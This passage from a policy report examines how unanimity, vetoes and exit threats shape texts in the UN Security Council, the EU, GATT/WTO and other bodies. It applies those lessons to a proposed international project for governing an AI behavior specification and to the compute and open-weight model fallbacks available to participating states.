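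The money games also could not produce a lowest common denominator, because every student wanted more of the same thing and none preferred a smaller change. A majority could not do much harm either, since the worst it could do was give somebody nothing. Miller and Vanberg acknowledge that their design leaves out the external costs that concerned Buchanan and Tullock. The experiments therefore showed the full delay that unanimity causes but little of its main benefit, the protection of minorities.

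The experimenters also assigned each fallback and told everyone what it was. A state would have to build its own fallback, and the others would have to guess how good it was. Miller and colleagues suspect that when fallbacks are private, people will act tough under unanimity to make theirs look better. That would add to the delay. In Bilbao, a collapse ended the game for all three students, so nobody could leave while the other two continued, or build something that made the others worse off.

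The stakes were also small. Students in Bilbao earned an average of €12 and played anonymously, in groups that changed after every game. Delegates would face the same colleagues for years and answer to voters, ministers or generals at home. They might be less willing than students to reject a good deal out of irritation. But they might also find it harder to accept the equivalent of 15 tokens out of 100, because they could have to defend the decision in parliament.

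## What the voting records of international bodies show

Real diplomats bargain for years over texts that matter to them, and some international bodies have kept voting records since the 1940s. But these bodies' voting rules were not assigned at random. Forethought cites a dataset of about 300 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005, in which small bodies and those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity. The European Union also requires unanimity on tax and security. If a body that requires unanimity is slow, the cause could be its voting rule or the subjects its members argue about.

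### Vetoes in the Security Council

The UN Security Council has the fullest record. Its five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes against 265 proposals by April 7, 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Russia and China vetoed another draft together in September, and Russia vetoed one alone in October, which brings the total to 323.

| Permanent member | All vetoes | Vetoes on admitting new UN members | Vetoes since 1990 |
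|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 158 | 51 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These figures leave out two vetoes cast in private meetings, which no official record attributes to a state. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) excludes vetoes of membership applications because the Soviet Union sometimes blocked the same applicant several times. Without those vetoes, the gap between Russia and the United States shrinks from 64 to 20.

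Vetoes in the UN Security Council have become more frequent, although the veto rule has not changed. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 30 vetoed drafts from 1990 to 2014, or 1.2 a year, and 37 in the next ten years, or 3.7 a year. The same five states held the veto throughout, so relations among them must explain much of the difference.

Vetoes also cluster around a few subjects. Sievers and Daws list 58 draft resolutions that permanent members blocked between 2000 and September 2025, of which 19 concerned the Middle East, including the Palestinian question, and 18 concerned Syria. Members of a joint AI project might likewise agree on most clauses but repeatedly fail to agree on a few.

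### Drafts that nobody puts to a vote

Sponsors often shelve a draft when a permanent member threatens to veto it. Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2024) explains that this is hard to document, because sponsors usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect the Council to adopt it. The most effective threats may therefore not appear in the voting record.

In 2025, members of the UN Security Council tried for months to agree on a resolution or a formal statement about the civil war in Myanmar. They managed only one press statement, largely because China and Russia resisted, though nobody cast a veto. Myanmar's delegate later complained of "de facto vetoes", according to a UN account of a General Assembly debate. Global Policy Forum, a critic of the veto, describes how private warnings can lead other members to change their positions before a vote.

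Other sponsors force a vote they know they will lose, to put each state's position on record. Sievers and Daws (2019) describe this as a growing practice in *As seen with Venezuela, Council members are increasingly using votes to highlight their differences*. Part of the rise in vetoes may therefore reflect a greater willingness to disagree in public.

Vetoes can become less frequent even as members agree less. In the Security Council, they fell from eight in 2024 to four in 2025, the lowest number since 2021, according to the United Nations' summary of the year. But the Council also adopted only 44 resolutions in 2025, its fewest since 1991, and a smaller share of them were unanimous.

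### Comparing rules within one body

Comparing decisions that the same states make under different rules can reduce the selection problem. The Security Council's presidential statements and press statements need the support of all fifteen members, while its resolutions do not. The figures in this table come from Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

| Type of text | Support needed | Earlier yearly average | 2025 | Change |
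|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions | Nine votes and no veto | 58.9 (2014–2023) | 44 | −25% |
| Presidential statements | All fifteen members | 22 (2011–2020) | 8 | −64% |
| Press statements | All fifteen members | 87.9 (2013–2022) | 34 | −61% |

Output fell under both rules, but much more where every member had to agree. The voting rule may not explain the whole gap. Many resolutions renew missions or sanctions panels that would otherwise end, which gives members a stronger reason to compromise on them than on press statements.

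Only 27 of the UN Security Council's 44 resolutions in 2025 had the support of all fifteen members. If the Council had required unanimity, the other 17 would have failed or needed different wording. Those 17 include the Council's only resolutions that year on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

The American resolution on Ukraine also allows a direct comparison between the Council and the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, because the United States introduced its draft in both on the same day. The Assembly added references to Russia's invasion and Ukraine's sovereignty. The Council's text has neither, and Russia vetoed a European amendment on sovereignty there. This is good evidence that the veto diluted the Council's text, although the Assembly's far larger membership and weaker powers may also explain some of the difference.

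A veto holder can often weaken a text without voting against it. In 2025, the United States frequently got negotiators to remove references to climate change and gender. The Security Council also dropped two tasks from the UN mission in Colombia at the United States' request when it renewed the mission that October. This influence probably did not come from the veto alone, since the United States is also responsible for about 26% of the UN peacekeeping budget.

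### Delay in the European Union

The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, decides some matters unanimously and others by qualified majority, usually 55% of governments representing 65% of the population. Researchers can compare how long proposals take under the two rules. Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, found that majority voting sped up decisions, while a larger role for the European Parliament slowed them down.

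Averaging the time that completed laws took to pass would be misleading, because it would leave out proposals that were still pending. Survival analysis can include these by treating a proposal that has been pending for six years as one that takes at least six years. But it cannot include proposals that the European Commission never made because it expected a veto, so it may understate the effect of unanimity. The effect could also be overstated, because governments chose which subjects to move to majority voting and may have started with those where they already largely agreed.

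EU decisions about Ukraine show how a veto can delay a decision and how other governments can get around it. In December 2023, Hungary blocked a €50 billion aid package, which all 27 governments approved seven weeks later. At the same summit, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine.

In December 2025, the EU used an emergency provision to freeze Russian central bank assets indefinitely by qualified majority. Until then, the freeze had to be renewed unanimously every six months. A joint project to write an AI behavior specification might face similar pressure to reclassify a disputed clause so that an easier voting rule applied.

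### Deadlock at the Conference on Disarmament

Deadlock has been much more severe in the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that works by consensus. It completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and then negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. India blocked consensus on the test ban in 1996, so the ban's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The Conference has not produced a treaty since.

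The Conference on Disarmament often cannot start negotiating, because its members must agree on a new program of work each year. In 2009 they adopted one for the first time in over a decade, but Pakistan then prevented the Conference from carrying it out. The program expired at the end of the session, and members had to start again.

The consensus rule alone cannot explain this record, since the chemical weapons treaty passed under the same rule. The later agenda was harder: Pakistan, for example, opposed a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons because it would have left India with a larger stockpile. Under the veto-player model, we would expect deadlock here, because some members preferred no treaty to any treaty the others would accept.

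The test ban survived because another body could adopt it. The General Assembly has also acted on Syria when the Security Council was divided, including by creating a body in 2016 to collect evidence of serious crimes. An AI project would have no similar alternative unless its founders gave a second body the power to adopt a specification.

### Consensus where no rule requires it

Many organizations seek consensus even when their rules let them vote. Forethought notes that the World Bank and the IMF's executive board rarely hold formal votes, although both use weighted voting. The Security Council adopted 83.9% of its resolutions unanimously between 2014 and 2023, although its rules did not require unanimity. Comparisons of formal rules may therefore understate the effect of a strict unanimity requirement, because some bodies with majority rules also work mostly by consensus.

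According to Scherzinger's *One Theme to Unite them all*, scholars know surprisingly little about how the Council reaches unanimity. Forethought cites the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, who argued in 1980 that organizations with weighted voting had the highest degree of consensus. He credited their well-defined functions, objective criteria and competent staff. A project to write rules for a general-purpose AI could hire competent staff but would struggle to meet the other two conditions.

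States with a veto also let through texts they dislike. In 2025, China and Russia had serious misgivings about resolutions on Gaza and Haiti but abstained on both. China seems especially reluctant to stand alone. It cast 15 vetoes between 2007 and the end of 2025, all alongside Russia, and it often abstained when Russia alone vetoed a draft. The United Kingdom likewise backed down over large combustion plants once it had lost its allies.

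More formal attempts to restrain the veto have done less. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, but Sievers and Daws count another 17 vetoed drafts and three vetoed amendments by September 2025. The UN Charter also requires a state to abstain from certain votes on disputes it is party to. States obeyed this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, and since 1960 they have almost always ignored it. One difficulty is that members disagree about what counts as a dispute. A joint project that barred governments from voting on clauses about their own conduct would need someone with authority to decide when the bar applied.

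### When members have to renew a text

A behavior specification needs frequent revision, so the Security Council's renewals are a closer parallel than its one-off decisions. Two vetoes in 2026 show how much it matters what happens if a renewal fails.

In September, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran, although eleven of the fifteen Security Council members voted for it (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The sanctions stayed in force because, unlike the experts' mandate, they did not need a yearly vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had restored them a year earlier through a provision in the 2015 nuclear deal, though Russia and China dispute the validity of that move.

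The second case was the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975 and the Polisario Front wants to make independent. The Council had extended the mission repeatedly since 1991. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes two competing drafts that came to a vote on October 30. The American draft backed Moroccan sovereignty and would have ended the mission in April 2027. Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft would have extended the mission for a year, but it failed with three votes in favor, one against and eleven abstentions.

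The mission ceased operations two days later. Either draft would have extended it for at least six months, so the two governments' disagreement led to an outcome neither had proposed. Morocco welcomed the closure and the Polisario Front called it unacceptable, according to ABC News' *UN’s peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). The Polisario's representative had thanked Russia for its veto. In an AI project, a member that wanted the text to expire could similarly benefit from a dispute between two others.

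Frequent renewal also gives veto holders more chances to bargain. The United States often pushed for shorter extensions of UN missions in 2025, and it used some renewals to ask for plans to wind missions down. Disagreement can delay even routine decisions. The Council did not agree on who would chair its committees for 2025 until May 29, the longest such delay since records began in 1979. Until then, its monthly presidents handled urgent committee work, but only if no other member objected.

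These records suggest that members that got along could probably renew most of a specification's text without much trouble, even under unanimity, while the most contested clauses would probably end in deadlock or weaker wording. This could change quickly if relations between governments worsened, as they have in the Security Council.

The Council votes on each mission separately, so the dispute over Western Sahara did not close the mission in Colombia. A joint project might lack this advantage. If states had to renew an entire specification in a single vote, a dispute over political speech could delay an urgent correction to a clause on cyberattacks. Separate votes would avoid this but make it harder to assemble the package deals that can break a deadlock.

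## Cases in which states threatened to leave, or left

Governments often make exit threats in speeches or private meetings, so voting records contain little about them and case histories are more informative. For six negotiations, the table gives the voting rule, the fallback of the state that might have left, whether its partners believed it would leave, and the result.

| Talks | What a new text needed | Fallback | Did others believe it? | Result |
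|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1946 | Soviet consent | US: the only atomic bombs | Yes | No agreement |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Consent of each founder | Europe: no workable rival system | Europe never made the threat | American control, with a promise to renegotiate |
| World trade, 1990–94 | Consensus | US and European Community: a new trade body without the holdouts | Apparently | Holdouts accepted the package |
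| Postal rates, 2018–19 | A majority | US: setting its own rates from outside | Yes | The US could set its own rates from inside |
| UK and EU, 2015–16 | Unanimity | UK: trading from outside the EU | Partly | Small concessions |
| Pandemic agreement, 2025 | Two-thirds, but consensus in practice | US: its own health agencies and drug industry | Yes, it had given notice | The others adopted a text without it |

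Threats to leave are much more common than departures. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organizations. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10% of their threats. Some of the other 90% succeeded, since they include cases where the state stayed after getting what it wanted.

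### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or control all potentially dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had. Baruch also insisted that violators be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment.

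The Soviet Union expected the United States and its friends to outvote it in any such body, so the veto was its main protection. The plan would also have required it to admit inspectors and limit its own program while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out controls later. In December, the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet participation, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

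In the Baruch Plan talks, the United States had a very strong fallback that everyone found credible, yet it did not get its text. Washington could use the fallback to refuse a weaker deal, but could not use it to make Moscow accept a stronger one, because Moscow preferred its own bomb program to Baruch's terms. In bargaining-model terms, the two governments' disagreement values, by their own estimates, added up to more than the deal was worth. Historians still dispute whether either government would have accepted any plan, so the veto clause may not have been why the talks failed.

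Baruch's dispute was about punishing states. A joint AI project would need to do this less often if it trained most of its rules into the model, but the problem would return if the members also wanted the specification to bind their national AI programs.

### Intelsat, from 1964 to 1973

Intelsat, the satellite organization on which MacAskill based his plan, began with a similar imbalance but produced an agreement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realized they lacked the technology. They decided to negotiate as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

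They had some leverage anyway, because the United States wanted partners. Foreign governments had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. A shared system that served poorer countries would also be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, unlike one Washington had imposed.

The interim agreements of 1964 based votes on expected use. The United States received 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of decisions needed American support plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 points, so the United States needed some European votes. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a budget but could not block it if the other three partners voted with the United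 States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The partners' most valuable gain in 1964 was a promise that the United States would convene talks on permanent agreements and that every party would help shape them. All sides expected the American technical lead to shrink. The United States tried to keep the interim terms in place as long as it could.

The new talks opened in 1969 and ended in 1971, after Japan and Australia had proposed a compromise. At the final conference, a two-thirds majority could amend any unresolved part of the text. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. They also transferred management from Comsat, an American company, to Intelsat, with a transition period until 1979. The United States had wanted to keep a ban on separate regional systems, but the new text included a procedure for setting them up.

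These gains fit the theory that partners get better terms as their fallbacks improve. But the United States had promised to renegotiate long before Europe had a system of its own, and the amendment rule at the final conference probably helped too. The history of one organization isn't enough to show how much each of these causes mattered.

The later terms did not undo the effects of early American control. The United States had used that control to get a satellite design suited to worldwide coverage, instead of the system that the telephone company AT&T was planning for rich countries. Whoever controlled the first specification for a joint AI might gain a similar advantage, since later versions would start from it. Forethought suggests that Washington might again trade long-term influence for control at the start, but would be less willing if it expected its lead to grow.

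### The end of the Uruguay Round

World trade talks in the early 1990s are the best evidence that a text can favor states that are ready to leave. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dated from 1947, had about 100 members by 1990 and normally worked by consensus. In the Uruguay Round (1986–1994), the United States and the European Community wanted new rules on services, investment and intellectual property. Many developing countries had no interest in these rules. Raghavan (1990) reported in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform* that some of their diplomats said privately that they would not sign them.

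The existing rules made this a sensible plan. Two-thirds of the members could amend most of the GATT, but an amendment bound only those that accepted it. The most-favored-nation rule, which required members to give one another the best trade terms they gave anyone, could change only by unanimity. A country could therefore refuse everything new and still sell to American and European buyers on the old terms. (Members that had accepted a fundamental amendment could "invite" the others to withdraw, but they first needed the two-thirds.)

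The United States and the European Community tried to remove that fallback. In 1990 both circulated informal papers that treated the results as a single package, so a country could not accept one part without nearly all the rest. The United States proposed an agreement to succeed the GATT. The Community thought it unwise to leave the GATT at that stage, but wrote that if too few countries accepted the results, the idea of withdrawing could be "used as a leverage".

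The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* contains a new version of the GATT and declares it "legally distinct" from the 1947 one. After joining the WTO, the United States and the European Community eventually withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their promises under it to any country that stayed behind. Holdouts could have kept the 1947 agreement, but it would no longer have covered the two largest markets. The WTO package applied to every member, except for four agreements that stayed optional, including one on government procurement.

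The consensus rule was in force throughout. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) argues that trade rounds open with bargaining based on legal rules, in which consensus leaves everyone better off, and close with bargaining based on power, which produces lopsided results and may leave some members worse off than before. Steinberg calls this arrangement "organized hypocrisy". He thinks powerful states keep the consensus rule partly because they learn from the discussions what other members want, which helps them set the agenda.

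In the Uruguay Round, the most reluctant states and the states best able to leave were different, so the result shows which group had more influence. If the reluctant developing countries had set the limit, the new text would have contained little on intellectual property. Instead, it went much further than they wanted, as Gruber's theory of go-it-alone power predicts. The 1990 papers are unusually good evidence because they recorded the strategy years before it succeeded.

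The threat was probably not the only reason countries joined. Developing countries also won an end to quotas on their textile exports and a stronger system for settling disputes, and some might have accepted the package for those benefits. Raghavan, a critic of the plan, expected the gains in market access to be meager.

### Postal rates and whaling quotas

Exit threats can also work when a state wants one specific change. American officials complained that, under the Universal Postal Union's rules, the US Postal Service was subsidizing small packages from China and elsewhere. In October 2018, the United States gave formal notice that it would leave in a year, but said it would stay if talks fixed the problem.

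The union called a special congress for September 2019, weeks before the deadline. Members voted 78 to 57 against Washington's preferred option, which would have let every country set its own rates immediately. The next day they unanimously approved a slower version that let countries receiving very large volumes of mail, including the United States, set their own rates from July 2020. China supported the compromise, although one of its postal officials expected the rates China paid to almost triple. The head of the UPU said the deal had averted a member's possible exit, and the United States withdrew its notice.

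The threat was credible because it had a legal date and the United States could have set its own rates from outside. The demand was also easy to meet because rates can rise in small steps, and the compromise used thresholds to protect developing countries with little mail. A clause on political speech would be harder to adjust this way.

In 1959, several countries threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission over whaling quotas. The United Kingdom and Japan stayed after the commission adjusted its policies, while the Netherlands left and returned in 1962. In 1982, the commission agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling. It kept the moratorium even though Canada left that year, Iceland left in 1992, and Japan left after deciding to do so in 2018. The commission probably adjusted its policies after the 1959 threats because quotas would have achieved little without the whaling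 states, and kept the moratorium because by 1982 most members caught no whales and gave up little by letting the whaling states go.

### The United Kingdom before its 2016 referendum

In 2013, British prime minister David Cameron promised to renegotiate the country's terms of EU membership and then hold a referendum on leaving. Changing the EU treaties required all 28 governments to agree. One of Cameron's aims was to reduce migration from the rest of the EU, but the existing treaties guaranteed free movement and would stay in force if the talks failed.

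The deal of February 2016 partly met most of Cameron's requests. The United Kingdom would be exempt from the treaties' commitment to "ever closer union", and countries outside the euro gained some protections. The United Kingdom could also limit in-work benefits for newly arrived EU workers for up to four years each, under a scheme lasting seven years. Free movement did not change. In June, 52% of voters chose to leave, and the deal lapsed.

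Cameron's threat was odd because he had made an exit possible but plainly hoped to campaign against it, and his government did little planning for a vote to leave. The other governments therefore had reason to think he would accept a modest offer. They did not want the United Kingdom to go, but they could run the EU without it, and a large concession might have led other members to ask for their own. If they thought a modest offer would keep the country in, they were wrong, but a better deal might not have changed the vote either.

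Members of a joint project could face the same uncertainty if a government let its voters or parliament decide whether to stay. Its negotiator could truthfully warn that the country might leave, but could not promise that any particular clause would prevent it.

### The pandemic agreement

In January 2025, the United States notified the World Health Organization that it would leave a year later (Ahmad, 2025, *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision*). The United States also stopped taking part in talks on a pandemic agreement. The remaining countries adopted the agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, on May 20, 2025.

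Leaving reduced the United States' influence over the text. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that such a broad and binding agreement would have been possible if the United States had stayed in the negotiations. They add that the agreement may cover fewer countries because the United States left, and that the loss of American contributions will probably weaken the organization's work. The case is a poor test of an exit threat because the United States was not offering to stay in return for particular wording.

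The departure of the United States, a reluctant member, did not end the deadlock over the hardest part of the agreement, an annex on how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that come from studying them. Governments had left the annex for later, and in September 2026 they were still meeting without reaching consensus, although *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes signs of slow convergence. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is ready. The dispute largely divides richer from poorer countries, so the American departure removed only one government from one side.

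### American withdrawals in 2026

The US exit from the WHO took effect in January 2026. That month, the Trump administration also announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them in the UN system, and withdrew from the Venice Commission, a European panel that advises on constitutional law. In late September it gave notice that it would leave the Group of States against Corruption, a European anti-corruption body that only Russia and Belarus had left before. The US departure from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, takes effect on December 31. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026) reports that the administration was considering further exits.

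Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the list of 66 includes only a handful of the about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations to which the United States belongs. The United States is staying in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. It is mostly leaving smaller bodies in which it has less influence. If this pattern held in an AI project, a powerful state with a veto would seldom need to leave and would be less likely to do so than one without.

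Few of these exits look like attempts to bargain over a text. The anti-corruption group's parent organization said it remained open to future cooperation but offered no changes. But UNESCO's history suggests that leaving can eventually bring results. The United States quit in the 1980s and returned in 2003, after budget cuts and an overhaul of hiring, though it also wanted support for the war on terror. It left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, partly to stop China from setting standards in its absence.

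### When leaving changes the text

Case histories can show how a threat worked, especially where negotiators wrote down their plans at the time, but not how often threats work. People remember the Uruguay Round because the strategy succeeded. A threat that everyone ignored leaves little to study, and one that succeeded quietly may leave no record. The United States also plays a leading part in five of the six negotiations in the table, so the results may reflect American power more than the effect of exit threats.

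Larger datasets help with this but have their own bias. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are more likely to leave when their views have moved away from other members' and their relative power is declining. Such states would struggle to get their way by any method. Rising powers can wait for better terms, and dominant ones may never have to threaten to leave. So even though exit alone has been found to rarely lead to deep reform, the few states whose threats are most serious could still have strong influence.

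The effect on the remaining members is also mixed. *Between Crisis and Revival* finds that the changes following threats and exits often strengthen regional organizations. In a study of 532 organizations, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that the departure of an economically powerful state seems to help an organization survive, sometimes because it prompts reform, while the departure of founders can hasten its end. The strongest member of a joint AI project would probably be both economically powerful and a founder, so its departure could have either effect.

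The cases fit the models' prediction that an exit threat shifts a text in the threatening state's favor only if the others would lose more from the exit than from giving in. Countries gave in and accepted the Uruguay Round package because they would otherwise have lost access to their best customers. In 1946 the Soviet Union preferred its bomb program to the deal, and the EU could carry on without the United Kingdom. The threat must also come with terms the others can meet, as it did in the postal dispute but not in the WHO's case.

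A threat to leave a joint AI project would be more effective if other members might follow the state into a rival project. After the United Kingdom left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries left within five years. Intelsat's European members could not credibly threaten to leave in 1964, but they got a commitment to renegotiate, which was worth more to them than any vote they had at the time.

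## How credible a national fallback project is today

A government that left a joint AI project in late 2026 could fall back on a model that anyone can download and that is only months behind the best. Keeping pace with the best models would be much harder. The United States could clearly do it alone. China comes closest among the rest, but it has far less hardware.

### Computing power and training costs

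Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute (the capacity of its AI chips) has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future, estimates that Europe has about 5%.

| Region | Share now | Forecast for 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Just under 70% |
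| China | About 10% | 15% |
| Europe | About 5% | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else | About 13% (the remainder) | 11% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The forecast is in gigawatts of electricity, which overstates China's computing capacity because its chips use more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 11% in gigawatts but only 5% in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. "Europe" here also includes the United Kingdom and Norway, so the European Union's share is smaller.

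Private companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government would need their cooperation for a national program, but could probably get it more easily than a European government could take over an American-owned data center in its territory.

The cost of a frontier training run is harder to establish. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $700 million. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released five months later, scored almost the same on Epoch's index of general ability (146.5 against 147.4) with less than 1% of the computation, or about $6 million on the same assumptions. These sums leave out staff, experiments and failed runs,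 and Epoch labels its Grok 4 figure speculative. Even so, the difference is so large that catching up with a leading model must cost far less than building one first.

Building a leading AI system may soon be too expensive for most governments. MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" assumes that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Epoch AI estimates that the entire AI industry's capital spending is close to that amount per year.

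### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, putting it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

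The gap seems wider in cybersecurity. Epoch measured it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found a gap of four to seven months this year, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well below the leading American models.

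Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows how quickly a fallback can become outdated. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that on October 23 the model scored 55 on an index of AI ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. By December 4, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), presumably because newer ones had come out.

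Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers the model's 2.8 trillion parameters for download. At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of about 20 of Huawei's newest chips, so any of MacAskill's nine founders could run a copy, though serving a whole country would take many more chips. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that governments can also customize such models. A state that left the joint project could therefore write its entire specification itself, but its AI would be somewhat weaker than the one it gave up. Losing that capability might be acceptable if the dispute was about political speech, but not if it was about defending power grids.

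### The programs a state could fall back on

China has the strongest program outside the United States. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all train capable models, but they are short of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. That output depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

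Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a rough guide to what a fallback site would cost. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. On the assumptions above, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months, or longer in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. The site has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee.

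Part of China's program may depend on its rivals. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the accusation. If the accusation is true, China could find it harder to keep up with a joint project that restricted access to its best models. But Chinese firms are learning to do without American hardware. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

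Europe has less to fall back on. The French company Mistral trains its own models, and the EU plans "gigafactories", large computing centers for AI. But the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute for frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch's data. Europe 2031 projects that the continent will have about 2 gigawatts of AI compute by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, if companies and governments build most of what they have announced. A more ambitious policy could raise Europe's share to 15%, but most of the extra capacity would arrive in 2030 or 2031. Until then, a European government that left a joint project would probably rely on Mistral or adapted Chinese models.

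A joint program by middle powers, such as MacAskill's "Airbus for AGI", is still mostly an idea. South Korea has announced about 4 gigawatts of large data centers, and Canada 3.6. If they pooled these with all the compute Europe expects to have, the total would be around 8% of the world's AI compute in 2031. That might be enough to stay within several months of the leaders, given what DeepSeek has done with little compute. However, American companies may own much of the pooled capacity.

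### Withholding inputs and closing markets

A state without a good AI program can still damage other countries' programs. MacAskill's list of threats includes refusing to supply chips or chipmaking machines, selling them to China instead, closing markets to American AI, and forbidding citizens to work on American projects. (It also includes cyberattacks and war, which allies would hardly threaten over the wording of a clause.)

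| Threat | How soon it would hurt | Cost to the state making it | How easily it could reverse course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a rival AI | Weeks with an open-weight model, years for a frontier program | Billions of dollars for one large site | It could stop, but would not recover the money |
| Withholding chipmaking machines | Slowly, since factories keep the machines they have | Lost exports and probable retaliation | Sales could resume, but buyers may have developed substitutes |
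| Withholding memory or finished chips | Within months | Much the same | Much the same |
| Closing its market | As soon as the ban takes effect | Its own firms and citizens lose access to the best AI | Easily |

The Netherlands seems to have the best threat of this kind. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of leading AI chips, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* (2026), a data vendor's briefing. But the Netherlands could not easily target the United States alone. Most of the machines that make American AI chips are in Taiwan, so the Dutch government would have to cut off TSMC, which supplies almost everyone. The United States could then retaliate by withholding chips that its own companies design.

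Withholding memory would give South Korea leverage more quickly, because every new AI chip needs it. Huawei's difficulties show how much a shortage can hurt, but an embargo has limits. Export controls have left China's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's, yet its best models are only months behind the leading models. An embargo might harm a leader more than a follower, since a leader has nobody ahead of it to copy.

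Embargoes are also easy to undo. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The state imposing an embargo can therefore offer quick relief in exchange for a clause. The target will probably keep trying to replace the missing supplier anyway.

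Threatening to refuse market access could work for the European Union, since Europe accounts for about a quarter of the world economy. But chips are scarce, so an AI company that lost its European customers could sell much of the freed capacity elsewhere. The threat would be stronger if chip supply caught up with demand.

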